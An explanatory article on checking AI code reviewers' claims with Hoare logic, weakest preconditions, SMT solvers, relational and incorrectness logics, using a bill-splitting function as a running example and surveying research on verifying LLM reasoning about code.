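# Using Hoare logic to check whether AI code reviewers understand the programs they approve

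## What a Hoare triple says and how a machine checks it

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it goes into the shared code. An AI code reviewer is a language model, or a group of them, that does this reading. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a developer proposes a change as a "pull request", and the site's own reviewer, Copilot, comments on particular lines and gives each comment a severity label, usually in under 30 seconds according to GitHub's documentation. Some tools only comment, such as Anthropic's *Code Review*, whose agents look for logic errors, security holes and regressions but neither approve nor block a pull request. Others can now approve changes. Since September 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot submit an approval that counts toward the number a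 repository requires, though the setting is off by default. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, the open-source machine-learning library, lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the project's own maintainers. PyTorch's system is modeled on one that Meta uses to merge low-risk changes automatically.

An approval can be very short. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, Claude posts only a brief confirmation comment when the agents find no issues. Someone who reads "approved" doesn't learn what the reviewer took the code to do, so they can't check that understanding against the code. If the approval was a mistake, they find out only when the change breaks something. Now suppose the change adds a function that divides a sum of money into equal shares, and the reviewer writes, "Approved.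 The shares always add up to the total." The second sentence is a claim about the program that is either true or false. Hoare logic, a system of rules from the late 1960s, can turn that claim into a formula, which a computer can then try to prove or refute without asking the reviewer anything.

### States, assertions and triples

The function in question takes a total, in cents, and a number of people n:

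```
split(total, n):
    q := total div n
    return n copies of q
```

The sign := means "becomes", and div is whole-number division, which throws the remainder away, so 7 div 2 is 3.

The state of a program at some moment is the value of each of its variables at that moment. After the first line of split(100, 4) the state is total = 100, n = 4, q = 25. An assertion is a logical formula about the state at a given point in the program, such as n ≥ 1. A Hoare triple puts one assertion before a piece of code and another after it:

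{P} S {Q}

P is the precondition, S the code and Q the postcondition. The triple means: if P holds and S runs to its end, then Q holds. One of the small examples in the University of Maryland's *Hoare Logic* (2026), a set of course slides, is {x = 5} x := x * 2 {x = 10}. The reviewer's sentence about split becomes

{total ≥ 0 ∧ n ≥ 1} split(total, n) {the shares add up to total}

where ∧ means "and". The reviewer never mentioned the precondition. It is a charitable addition, since nobody splits a bill among zero people and it would be cheap to refute the claim that way.

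A triple covers every starting state that satisfies P, whereas a test runs the function on only one input. Williams College's *Reasoning About Code, Part 1* points out that this leaves effectively infinitely many inputs untested. A triple is invalid if S can start in even one state where P holds and finish in a state where Q is false. Starting states in which P is false don't affect whether the triple is valid.

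The triple requires Q to hold only if S runs to its end. A program that loops forever never reaches a state in which Q could fail, so it satisfies every triple written about it (Torlak, 2014, *Reasoning about Programs*). This weaker reading is called partial correctness. Total correctness also requires S to finish whenever P holds at the start.

The idea behind Hoare triples is older than Hoare's notation. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to each arrow of a flowchart. For each box, he required a proof that if the proposition on the way in was true, the proposition on the way out would be true as well. By induction on the number of steps, if the first arrow's proposition is true at the start, the last arrow's proposition is true when the program stops. Floyd called the formula to prove at each box a verification condition and a set of values that makes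 it false a counterexample, and both terms are still used. He credited the underlying ideas to Perlis and Gorn. Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, moved the method from flowcharts to program text and gave it axioms and rules of inference, like those of geometry. Hoare wrote P {Q} R, with braces around the program, and later writers moved the braces to the assertions. Hoare's rules can show that a given precondition is sufficient, and Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, set out to calculate the weakest sufficient precondition.

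### Working backwards from the postcondition

The weakest precondition of S for Q, written wp(S, Q), is the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees Q after S runs. In an example from Williams College, S is x := y followed by x := x + 1, and Q is x > 0. The preconditions y = 117 and y > 100 both guarantee Q, but the weakest is y + 1 > 0, because any starting state that violates it ends with x at zero or below. Dijkstra's version also requires S to terminate, so it corresponds to total correctness.

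When the triple {P} S {Q} also requires S to terminate, it is valid exactly when P implies wp(S, Q). This is useful because it replaces a claim about a program with an ordinary formula about numbers that contains no program.

For code without loops, three rules are enough to calculate wp:

- Assignment: wp(x := E, Q) is Q with E in place of x.
- Sequence: wp(S1; S2, Q) = wp(S1, wp(S2, Q)).
- Conditional: wp(if B then S1 else S2, Q) = (B ⇒ wp(S1, Q)) ∧ (¬B ⇒ wp(S2, Q)).

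(⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not".) The assignment rule works backwards, from what must be true after the assignment to what must be true before it. Hoare reasons that anything true of x after the assignment must have been true of E before it, because x got its value from E. He assumes that evaluating E has no side effects. The sequence rule starts at the last statement and uses its precondition as the postcondition of the statement before. The conditional rule covers both branches, each under the condition that leads the program into it.

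Here is the calculation for split, with a variable called shares to hold the result. It reads from the bottom up:

```
{ n·(total div n) = total }
q := total div n
{ n·q = total }
shares := n copies of q
{ the shares add up to total }
```

The sum of n copies of q is n·q, which gives the middle line. Substituting total div n for q gives the top line. The program also needs n ≥ 1, because division by zero would stop it, but the charitable precondition already implies this.

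The reviewer's claim therefore reduces to n·(total div n) = total for every total ≥ 0 and n ≥ 1. This is false, because the equation holds only when n divides total. For example, if total = 100 and n = 3, then q is 33 and the three shares add up to 99, one cent short. Adding "n divides total" to the precondition makes the triple valid.

The counterexample shows that what the reviewer wrote is false, but it doesn't show that split has a bug. The people who asked for split may have been happy to keep the leftover cent in the till.

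A verifier can check a review's claims one at a time because of a property that Dijkstra listed for every wp: the weakest precondition for "Q1 and Q2" is the weakest precondition for Q1 together with the weakest precondition for Q2. If the reviewer had written that the shares are all equal and add up to the total, the verifier could check those two claims separately. The first is true for any n ≥ 1, because every share is the same q, and the second fails when a total of 100 is split into 3 shares.

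Split has no branches, so the conditional rule needs another example. *Lecture 25*, from a university course on verification, has a deliberately odd function for tripling a whole number k. If k < 5 it returns 12, and otherwise it computes k·2 and adds k. The postcondition is that the result equals 3k. By the rule, the weakest precondition is

(k < 5 ⇒ 12 = 3k) ∧ (k ≥ 5 ⇒ 2k + k = 3k)

The second half is always true, and the first half rules out every k below 5 except 4. That leaves k ≥ 4, which for whole numbers is the same as the lecture's precondition, 3 < k. A reviewer would be wrong to flag a bug here after glancing at "return 12", and also wrong to approve the function for all k.

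A checker can also work forwards from P by computing the strongest postcondition, the most precise assertion that must hold when S finishes after starting in a state satisfying P. The triple is valid for partial correctness when this assertion implies Q. If split starts with total = 100 and n = 3, the strongest postcondition implies that the shares sum to 99.

### Loops

Torlak notes that wp for a loop can't be found by substituting into the postcondition, as it can for an assignment. Dijkstra defined it as the condition that, for some k, the loop is guaranteed to stop with Q true after at most k passes. This definition is little help in computing wp, because k has no upper limit.

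The way around it is a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop and after every pass through it. Hoare's rule is that if {I ∧ B} S {I} is valid, then so is

{I} while B do S {I ∧ ¬B}

If one pass of the loop body preserves I, then any number of passes preserves it. When the loop stops, its condition B is false.

Hoare's own worked example happens to be the operation that split depends on. It divides by repeated subtraction, with all variables non-negative whole numbers. With his x and y renamed to total and n, it goes:

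```
r := total; q := 0
while n ≤ r do
    r := r − n; q := q + 1
```

The invariant is total = r + n·q. It holds on entry because substituting 0 for q and total for r gives total = total + n·0, which is true for any inputs. Each pass preserves it because working backwards through the body gives total = (r − n) + n·(q + 1), which simplifies to the invariant. When the loop exits, the invariant still holds and n ≤ r is false, so total = r + n·q with r < n. Hoare's formal proof took twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious".

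The result gives more information about split than the counterexample alone. Since n·q = total − r, the shares fall short of the total by the remainder r, which is at most n − 1 cents.

Hoare's proof needs no precondition because it establishes only partial correctness, which doesn't require the program to finish. If n = 0, the program subtracts zero from r forever, but the triple is still valid. Proving total correctness also requires a quantity that can't keep decreasing forever. Dijkstra called this the variant function, a whole number that stays at or above zero and drops by at least one on every pass. Here r works, but only if n ≥ 1. Floyd's more general argument allows the quantity to come from any ordered set without an infinite descending sequence.

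Somebody has to supply the invariant. Dijkstra thought that this step, unlike designing a conditional, called for "invention", and finding good invariants is still a large part of the work. A true invariant can still be too weak to establish the postcondition, in which case the check fails on a correct program, which Torlak calls a false alarm.

### Handing the formula to a solver

Floyd saw in 1967 that most of this work is clerical. He suggested that a programmer need only annotate the entrances of a program and one point in each innermost loop, and that a "verifying program" could fill in the rest and try to prove it. Modern verifiers work similarly. A programmer writes the code with its precondition, postcondition and loop invariants. The verifier calculates the verification conditions and passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for formulas about numbers, arrays and similar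 data. Filliâtre's *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)* gives some of Floyd's original examples in Why3, one such verifier. The program that sums an array needs one line each for the precondition, postcondition, invariant and variant.

Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in. It marks preconditions with the word `requires` and postconditions with `ensures`. Since n copies of q add up to n·q, a version of split that returns only the common share is enough to state the reviewer's claim:

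```
method Split(total: int, n: int) returns (q: int)
  requires total >= 0 && n >= 1
  ensures n * q == total
{
  q := total / n;
}
```

Dafny checks that the postcondition holds at the point where the method returns. It also checks conditions that nobody wrote down, such as that no divisor is zero, which the clause n >= 1 guarantees here. To do this, it translates the method into verification conditions and sends them to a solver, typically Z3.

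The solver's basic job is to search for values that make a formula true, whereas the verifier wants to know whether a formula is true for all values. So the verifier negates it. As *Lecture 25* explains, the question for the solver is whether any values exist for which "P implies wp(S, Q)" fails. Written by hand for split (Dafny's real output is much longer), the query is:

```
(declare-const total Int)
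(declare-const n Int)
(assert (not (=> (and (>= total 0) (>= n 1))
                 (= (* n (div total n)) total))))
(check-sat)
```

Operators come first in this notation, so (* n q) is n times q. The correct answer is "sat", for satisfiable, because some pairs of total and n make the negated formula true. Each such pair is a counterexample to the reviewer's claim. The solver may return a pair other than 100 and 3, such as total = 1 and n = 2, where each person gets nothing. For the tripling function the correct answer is "unsat", because no whole number above 3 makes the negated formula true. This proves the triple for all of those numbers.

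Sometimes the solver gives neither answer. Whole-number arithmetic with multiplication is undecidable, which means that no method can settle every question about it. According to Dafny's documentation, products of two variables, and any division or remainder, make the solver fall back on incomplete heuristics that often fail to reach an answer. The formula for split has both a product of variables and a division. A person can see the answer in seconds, but formulas of this kind are hard for solvers, so even short code can produce a hard query.

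Hoare's rules are sound, meaning that any triple they prove is true. Torlak explains that they are complete only in a relative sense, because they can prove every true triple provided that something else decides the implications between assertions. In a verifier, the solver decides those implications, so the theoretical limits of automation also lie there.

Another assumption in the query is that integers have no largest value, as in mathematics, but most running programs use integers of a fixed size. In 1969, Hoare considered what 3 + 1 should be on a machine that has only the numbers 0 to 3. There might be no result, so that the program never completes the operation, or the answer might stay at 3 or wrap around to 0. All three arithmetics obey the same basic axioms, so a proof that uses only those axioms holds on any of the machines. Any proof that relies on further properties of the arithmetic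 must specify the machine. Ignoring the size limit is safe for split if the inputs fit, because n·q is never larger than total and nothing can overflow. For a function that added the shares of many bills, overflow could well matter, and the claim would need a bound on the sizes.

### Proof assistants

With a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), by contrast, someone supplies the proof and the system checks every step. *Lecture 25* compares using Coq with using Dafny. Coq shows the user the current goal and the facts available for proving it, and the user applies commands called tactics that change the goal bit by bit until nothing remains to be proved. Dafny doesn't display a goal, so the user reads an error message, guesses which fact the solver was missing, adds it as an assertion and runs the verifier again.

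The repaired claim is that if n ≥ 1 and n divides total, then n·(total div n) = total. In Dafny, one would submit the method with the stronger precondition and see whether it verifies. In a proof assistant, one would write out the argument. Since n divides total, there is some k with total = n·k. Because n is at least 1, dividing n·k by n gives k. Multiplying by n gives n·k, which is total. Each sentence of the argument becomes a step or two, and the system rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones. One can also disprove the original claim in a proof assistant by stating that there are a total and an n for which the shares do not add up, supplying total = 100 and n = 3, and having the system do the arithmetic.

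*Lecture 25* describes Coq proofs as tedious and interactive proof as unlikely ever to be as convenient as automation. But interactive proof can handle programs that automatic verifiers handle poorly or not at all, including ones with several threads running at once. For these, the lecture describes Iris, a framework for separation logic (an extension of Hoare logic to shared memory), as the most advanced tool.

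Dafny and proof assistants also differ in what one has to trust. A Dafny proof is only as reliable as the translation into formulas and the solver, both large programs that could contain mistakes. A proof assistant relies on a comparatively small checker, often called the kernel, and on a faithful definition of what the program means. The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it, so even the reviewer whose claim is in doubt may write it.

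## Turning an approval into claims a verifier can judge

A verifier can't check a bare "approved", so the reviewer has to state what the approval is based on. For split, a fuller review might read, "Each share is the total divided by n, rounded down. Nothing else changes. This is what the billing team asked for." The first two sentences are descriptive claims about what the code does, and a verifier can check them against the code alone. The last sentence is a normative claim about what somebody wanted, which can't be determined from split. To judge it, the verifier needs a reference specification, which is a precondition and postcondition, fixed independently of the reviewer, for what the code should do. Boehm made a similar distinction in 1984 between building the product right and building the right product, as Amster, Baker and colleagues note in *claimcheck* (2026).

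Many review comments mix descriptions of what the code does with judgments about whether it meets a requirement. "Correctly splits the total" sounds descriptive, but "correctly" implies a requirement that the reviewer hasn't stated. A verifier can't check the comment until someone specifies what a correct result would be.

Researchers who study AI reviewers already break comments into separate claims. *HalluJudge* (2026) counts a claim as grounded only if the diff, the list of changed lines, fully supports it, and treats a comment with any ungrounded claim as a hallucination. The diff is a narrow basis for judging claims because the effect of a change often depends on unchanged functions that it calls. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), which is about the reasoning of coding agents, a language model traces each claimed behaviour through the relevant code. Two of the researchers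 checked a sample of the claims the model flagged as faulty, but they didn't look for faulty claims it had missed because that would have taken too much work. A solver could judge the claims instead of a language model if each claim were written as a formula.

### A formula for each kind of statement

"Each share is the total divided by n, rounded down" becomes an ordinary Hoare triple, with "every share = total div n" as the postcondition. "Nothing else changes" becomes a frame condition, a statement of what the code leaves unchanged. With total₀ and n₀ as names for the starting values, it is:

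{total = total₀ ∧ n = n₀} split(total, n) {total = total₀ ∧ n = n₀}

Without the frame condition, a version of split could overwrite total with 99 and then return three shares of 33. The shares would add up to the new total, so this version would satisfy the claim that the original split failed. Real programs have too many variables to list every one that stays the same, so it is easier to list what the code may change. *Relational Logic with Framing and Hypotheses* (2016) includes such a list, which it calls a write effect, in the formal judgement.

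"This refactoring changes no behaviour" is about two programs, and a Hoare triple has room for only one. Benton's relational Hoare logic, which *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) describes, has judgements of the form

S₁ ~ S₂ : Ψ ⇒ Φ

where Ψ relates the two starting states and Φ relates the two final states. (The arrow separates "before" from "after" here.) Benton developed it to verify compiler optimizations, such as moving a calculation out of a loop when its result never changes. To express equivalence, *Alignment Completeness for Relational Hoare Logics* (2021) makes both relations the identity, so that programs starting in the same state must finish in the same state.

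Suppose a change to split replaces div with Hoare's division by repeated subtraction. Writing ⟨1⟩ for the old version's variables and ⟨2⟩ for the new one's, the claim is:

old ~ new : total⟨1⟩ = total⟨2⟩ ∧ n⟨1⟩ = n⟨2⟩ ⇒ q⟨1⟩ = q⟨2⟩

This is true as long as total ≥ 0 and n ≥ 1. It fails for refunds, where total is negative. If total = −7 and n = 2, the old version returns −3 or −4, depending on how the language rounds, while the new loop stops immediately with q = 0. A reviewer who wrote "no behaviour changes" without stating a condition would be wrong. Checking the claim requires no opinion about what split should do, because the old program serves as the reference specification. Both versions lose the leftover cent, but they are still equivalent for ordinary bills.

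Definitions of equivalence differ over programs that never stop. *Alignment Completeness* compares final states only when both programs terminate, so a refactoring that introduced an infinite loop could pass. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) requires that the two programs either both stop or both run forever, which is closer to what a reviewer would mean by equivalence.

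Their experiment suggests that models can judge equivalence much more reliably than they can prove it. Five current models each worked on 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages with unfamiliar symbols. In free-form answers, they gave the right verdict 90.6% of the time, but a verifier accepted only 56.4% of their first proofs. With feedback from the verifier, that rose to 79.7%. Proofs are harder to fake than verdicts. Since every pair was equivalent, a model could have scored 100% on the verdicts by always answering yes. Benchmarks such as EquiBench score only verdicts.

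Both programs in one of the pairs compute a row of a fractal image, and the optimized version resets two variables, x and y, at a different point in the loop. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly concluded that the programs were equivalent, but along the way it falsely claimed that x and y have the same values in both programs at the start of every pass through the outer loop. In one run they are (0, 0) in the original and (5, 0) in the optimized version. So a correct approval can be based on a false claim about the code. When Wang and colleagues asked the models to judge single steps from their own proofs, the models accepted 27 of the 411 steps that a solver had refuted.

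### "This is a bug"

Reviewers also object. Suppose one writes that split loses money. It's tempting to formalize this as

{total ≥ 0 ∧ n ≥ 1} split(total, n) {the shares add up to total or less}

This triple is valid, but it would also be valid for a version of split that never lost a cent. The postcondition of a Hoare triple must cover every final state that can occur, but it may also cover states that never occur. *Gradual Exact Logic* (2024) calls this over-approximation. It is suited to proving that nothing goes wrong, but it can't show that an error actually occurs.

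*Outcome Logic* (Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva, 2023) gives the example of a C program that calls malloc to allocate memory and then writes to it. If malloc returns null because the allocation failed, the write crashes the program. One can prove a Hoare triple with the postcondition "the write succeeded, or the program crashed". But the triple would still hold if every run succeeded, so it isn't evidence of a bug.

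O'Hearn's incorrectness logic reverses the requirement. The triple [P] S [Q], with square brackets, means that every state satisfying Q is reachable by running S from some state satisfying P. For split, the objection becomes

[total ≥ 0 ∧ n ≥ 1] split(total, n) [total = 100 ∧ n = 3 ∧ every share = 33]

The postcondition has to be this specific. "The shares add up to less than the total" would make the triple invalid, because it includes states that split never produces, such as two people getting one cent each out of 100. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) sets out the rule for adjusting triples, which is also the reverse of Hoare logic's: one may widen the precondition and narrow the postcondition. O'Hearn has a separate form for crashes, [P] S [er: Q], which *On Incorrectness Logic and Kleene Algebra with Top and Tests* (2021) explains as requiring that the runs end in an error.

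A Hoare triple can demonstrate a bug only when the inputs it describes are certain to trigger it. The triple {total = 100 ∧ n = 3} split(total, n) {the shares add up to 99} is valid, and since split always finishes, it shows that a cent goes missing. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* makes the same point about triples for inputs certain to end in an error. The approach works for split because the same input always gives the same result, but not for the malloc program, which may crash on one run and succeed on the next from the same starting state.

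Zilberstein and colleagues point out that incorrectness logic can't easily express which conditions are sufficient to trigger a bug, which is often the first thing a developer asks. For deterministic code, a failing input is probably the best thing a reviewer can offer, since anyone can run it. This is also true when a reviewer objects to a refactoring. For example, total = −7 and n = 2 are enough to show that behaviour changed. *An Under-Approximate Relational Logic* (2020) provides rules for proving such violations in general.

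The statement "this is a bug" usually includes a normative claim about what the program should do, and a verifier needs the reference specification to judge that claim. Almost anyone would call a crash a failure, but three shares of 33 are a failure only if somebody wanted them to add up to 100.

### Three ways to approve wrong code

Suppose the billing team did write down what it wanted: for any total ≥ 0 and n ≥ 1, the shares add up to the total and no two differ by more than a cent. Call the precondition P and the postcondition Q. The reviewer's claim is a different triple, {P′} split {Q′}. Hoare logic connects them through the rule of consequence, which Poroor (2021), in *Natural Hoare Logic*, gives in this form:

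If P ⇒ P′, {P′} S {Q′} and Q′ ⇒ Q, then {P} S {Q}.

Every input that the team allows is one that the reviewer considered, the code does what the reviewer claimed on those inputs, and whatever the reviewer claimed is enough for the team. If all of that holds, the code meets the reference specification. Split doesn't meet it, as 100 cents among three people shows. So anyone who approves split, for whatever reason, must have gone wrong in at least one of these places. Here is one review for each:

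| Review | True of split? | P ⇒ P′? | Q′ ⇒ Q? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The shares are equal and add up to the total." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "If n divides the total, the shares are equal and add up to it." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "No two shares differ by more than a cent." | Yes | Yes | No |

The reviewer who wrote "the shares are equal and add up to the total" misdescribed the code. The one who wrote "if n divides the total" described it accurately but relied on an extra assumption. Perhaps that reviewer never thought about remainders, or believed that the callers of split rule them out. The remaining reviewer's claim is true but too weak, because it covers only half of what the team asked for, and the missing cent concerns the other half. A solver can check the two implications like any other formula, since neither contains a program.

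Q′ ⇒ Q can fail because a claim is too weak or because it conflicts with the reference specification. The review from the start of this section, "Each share is the total divided by n, rounded down," is true and determines the result completely. But when total = 100 and n = 3, it forces three shares of 33, which don't add up to 100 as the specification requires. "No two shares differ by more than a cent" is only too weak, since it allows 34, 33 and 33. A solver can distinguish the two cases by checking whether Q′ and Q can both hold for every allowed input. If they can't, the reviewer understood what the code computes and approved it anyway, either without knowing what the team wanted or without comparing the code's behavior with it.

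Whether a condition counts as an extra assumption or a weak claim depends partly on how one writes the triple. Moving "if n divides the total" from the precondition to the postcondition turns an extra assumption into a weak claim, so it helps to always put conditions on the input in the precondition. A reviewer who claims only partial correctness has also claimed too little if the team requires split to terminate.

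Failing one of the three conditions shows that the reviewer's claims don't support the approval, but the code may still be correct. Suppose someone repairs split so that it returns 34, 33 and 33, and a reviewer approves the repair because no share is negative. The approval is right, but the claim, though true, is far too weak to justify it.

### Checking an agent's claims about real code

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, built a check of roughly this shape for an agent that answers questions about code. The agent, which runs on Google's Gemini models, can open files and search the code base, and it answers in prose. A language model then rewrites the answer as predicates in Datalog, a logic language made up of facts and rules, and a program called Soufflé works out what follows from them. They count an explanation as correct if two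 conditions hold:

CodeSemantics ⇒ AgentClaims

AgentClaims ⇒ VerificationCondition

CodeSemantics is a formal account of what the code does, AgentClaims is the set of predicates, and VerificationCondition is the property in question. The first condition holds if the claims are true of the code, and the second holds if they are enough to support the conclusion. The study checks only the second. It leaves the first, CodeSemantics ⇒ AgentClaims, to future work and suggests that an analysis tool such as CodeQL could supply the facts about the code.

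In their toy example, a program should pass only zeros to a function named output. The model writes the facts defNonZero("d", 2), meaning that line 2 gives d a nonzero value, and outputFn("d", 3), meaning that line 3 passes d to output. Together with a rule, these facts imply that the program is unsafe. The inference is valid, but nothing checks whether line 2 actually gives d a nonzero value.

The first real task was to explain 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. A testing tool had already caught the bugs, so the agent knew each one existed and had to find the cause. The verification condition was that some expression is uninitialized at one place, its value flows to another place, and the program uses it there. The agent ran five times on each bug, and human judges accepted 88 of the 100 explanations. Soufflé confirmed only 18 of those 88, mostly because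 the model's translation left out facts that were in its own prose. Repeating the translation five times and pooling the facts raised the number to 36, which covered 13 of the 20 bugs.

None of the 12 bad explanations passed, so a "yes" from the verifier was always right in this sample. The researchers seem too optimistic in arguing that pooling is sound in practice because each repetition only adds missing facts and the formal checks will catch any inconsistencies. The condition is met whenever a suitable chain of facts exists, so a false fact can complete a chain just as well as a true one, and only the unchecked condition would catch it.

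The second task had 20 hand-picked questions about whether two pieces of code were equivalent. Twelve came from CRQBench, a set of questions based on real code-review comments. Another seven came from changes that help protect C code against out-of-bounds memory access, and one came from the researchers' own work. The model wrote facts about where each program defines and uses its variables, how values flow between them, and which conditions control which lines. Soufflé then checked whether every variable of interest ended up equivalent in both programs. It treated functions with different names as different functions.

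The agent was wrong on eight of the 20, and the verifier caught six of those errors. In one, the agent assumed from their names that has_value() and IsEmpty() were exact opposites, and it still did so in a further test that supplied their definitions. In another, a change moved an assignment ahead of a check for failed memory allocation. This left a different value behind whenever the allocation failed, and the agent assumed that the calling code would handle it. The verifier missed the other two errors, in which the agent called equivalent programs different. It accepted nine of the agent's correct answers (one passage in the paper gives 12, but the tables and percentages give nine) and rejected the other three, including one about a switch statement rewritten as a chain of ifs.

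The verifier caught six of the agent's eight errors, and in all six the agent had said "equivalent" when the programs weren't. According to the paper's tables, the verifier answered "not equivalent" to 17 of the 20 questions, and a verifier that always gave that answer would have caught the same six errors. The actual verifier also correctly confirmed three of the eight equivalent pairs, and those confirmations are the useful part for a reviewer who wants to approve a refactoring.

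### From English to a formula

Translation was the bottleneck for Sistla and colleagues, and it is a weak point in any version of this check. If the formula doesn't mean what the reviewer meant, the verifier will judge the wrong claim. Translation also requires choosing which program variables the reviewer's words refer to. Poroor uses an explicit relation to tie a word such as "balance" to a particular variable, so that people can inspect the link.

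Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, compared a model's translations of software requirements with human ones. Their system, SpecVerify, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to turn English requirements into C assertions, which the verifier ESBMC then checked. The 58 requirements came from nine aerospace control systems by Lockheed Martin. Of the model's translations, 46 (79%) were logically equivalent to the human versions. Two lacked an assumption that the human translators had added, in one case that an aircraft weighs more than zero, which was not in the requirements. In two more, the model swapped a pair of requirements, so each assertion checked the wrong one. One of the human translations also contained an error, a constant 0 where there should have been a "+1", so the check ignored inputs above 50.

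SpecVerify completed verification for 27 of the 58 requirements, the same number as NASA's existing tool, CoCoSim. Most of the remaining checks ran out of time. SpecVerify also found an error that CoCoSim had missed. A routine picks the middle of three signals by choosing the one closest to their average. If one signal is enormous, rounding makes the other two look equally close, and the routine can pick the wrong one. CoCoSim calculates with exact fractions, so the error never appears in its analysis. A verifier can therefore misjudge even a well-translated claim if its arithmetic differs from that of the machine running the code.

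A translator that can see the code may also interpret the reviewer's claim too charitably. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) observe in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* that many systems assume the sentence is true of the code and use this assumption to choose between possible readings. In a code review, that would hide the errors one is looking for. Given "the shares always add up to the total", such a translator could quietly add "when n divides the total" and make a false claim true. Adding n ≥ 1 to the same claim was also charitable, though safer. It would be better to make the reviewer state the precondition.

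Their tool, Monty, generates several candidate formulas for the sentence and runs the code on automatic tests to see which ones hold. Because the sentence may be false, Monty keeps both the most faithful candidate that holds and the most faithful one that fails. If both are plausible, it asks the user about a concrete case on which they differ. In one example, the sentence is that inserting an element into a Java list at a valid index puts the new element at that index. In one candidate, "valid" meant less than the size of the list, which leaves out inserting at the end. On one dataset, 91.6% of the translations that Monty returned with a fairly small model were right, compared with 75% when the same model translated on its own. On a second dataset, the figures were 85% and 64%.

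To score how faithful a candidate is, Monty has a model describe the formula in English and compares the description with the original sentence. Amster and colleagues studied this step by itself. In their tool, one model translates the formula back into English without seeing the original, and another compares the two English texts. One of their Dafny contracts was supposed to describe removing the front element of an array. The back-translation described an array with "all elements except the last one", which revealed the mistake. The contract had passed verification, as did all 182 defective contracts in their test set, because the code satisfied them.

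Each score is the average of how often a method accepted faithful formulas and how often it rejected unfaithful ones. On Dafny contracts, the tool scored 93.1%, compared with 84.0% for a single model that saw the requirement and the contract together. Giving that single model a list of harmless rewrites and typical mistakes raised its score to 88.9%. The tool's back-translator did not normally see the original requirement, and when it did, the tool caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the unfaithful formulas. The tool's advantage may not last, since one of the stronger judges tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, already scored between 91% and 95% in a single call.

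Another approach is to translate the claim more than once and look for agreement. Simple voting is risky because models tend to repeat the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the last position at which a list decreases, or −1 if it never does. In 30 attempts, a model produced the correct formula five times and its most common wrong formula, which allowed −1 even for lists that do decrease, eight times. In the paper's method, the model writes the specification in two specially built languages whose formulas have different structures, and the specification is accepted only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best alternative tested, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one benchmark and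 42.9% on another.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats persistent disagreement between repeated translations of a sentence as a sign that it has more than one reasonable reading. "Splits the bill evenly," for example, could mean exactly equal shares or shares within a cent of each other. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of specifications in Lean, found that proving a specification equivalent to a reference formula doesn't guarantee that either matches the English. One task's description required dates in mm-dd-yyyy format but left open whether a single-digit month was acceptable.

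Poroor proposed paraphrasing the formula and asking the person who wrote the sentence, "Did you mean…?" People may not be good at answering that question, however. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested programmers on postconditions for Python functions, with explanatory comments that were sometimes wrong or incomplete, and found that the programmers judged poorly and were overconfident. Monty's concrete cases are probably easier to judge than formulas.

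An AI reviewer can answer such questions itself, but the wording matters. If it is asked whether three shares of 100 cents add up to 100, it can do the sum on the spot and drop "always" from its claim. It would be better to ask, before the verifier runs, whether the claim is meant to cover totals that aren't divisible by n.

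## Reading a verdict of proved, refuted or undecided

Once the reviewer's claim is translated into a formula, the verifier proves it, refutes it or leaves it undecided. A refutation comes with a counterexample, such as splitting 100 cents among three people for the original split. If the formula matches the claim, a refutation means the reviewer said something false about the code.

A proof shows that the claim is true for every input the precondition allows. It doesn't show whether the reviewer reached the claim by reading the code carefully or by guessing, because the proof would be the same either way.

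When the verdict is undecided, the reviewer may have been right or wrong. The verifier may run out of time or report that it couldn't prove the postcondition. Many tools display that report as an error, so it is easy to mistake for a refutation.

### A true claim that fails to verify

The repaired split, which returns 34, 33 and 33, gives everyone q cents and adds one cent for each of the first r people, where r is the remainder, total mod n:

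```
split(total, n):
    q := total div n
    r := total mod n
    i := 0; sum := 0
    while i < n do
        if i < r then share := q + 1 else share := q
        append share to the result
        sum := sum + share
        i := i + 1
```

Here i counts the people served so far and sum keeps a running total. The reviewer's claim is that if total ≥ 0 and n ≥ 1, then sum = total at the end. This is now true, and the following invariant proves it (min(i, r) is the smaller of i and r):

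sum = i·q + min(i, r) ∧ i ≤ n

After the loop has processed i people, each of them has q cents, plus one more if they are among the first r. For 100 cents and three people, q is 33 and r is 1, so the running sums are 34, 67 and 100. Before the loop, both sides of the equation sum = i·q + min(i, r) are zero. Each pass raises i·q by q and raises min(i, r) by one only if i < r, which matches what the pass adds to sum. When the loop exits, i is at least n, and the invariant guarantees that i is at most n, so i = n. Since the remainder r is smaller than n, min(n, r) = r, so sum = n·q + r, which is total.

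If we now delete the invariant and run the verifier again, it can't prove that sum = total, even though the code and the claim haven't changed and the claim is still true. According to Dafny's documentation, the verifier may assume only the invariant at the top of each pass, and otherwise treats the variables as if they could hold any values. Without the invariant, it has to allow for i = 3 and sum = 0 when the loop exits.

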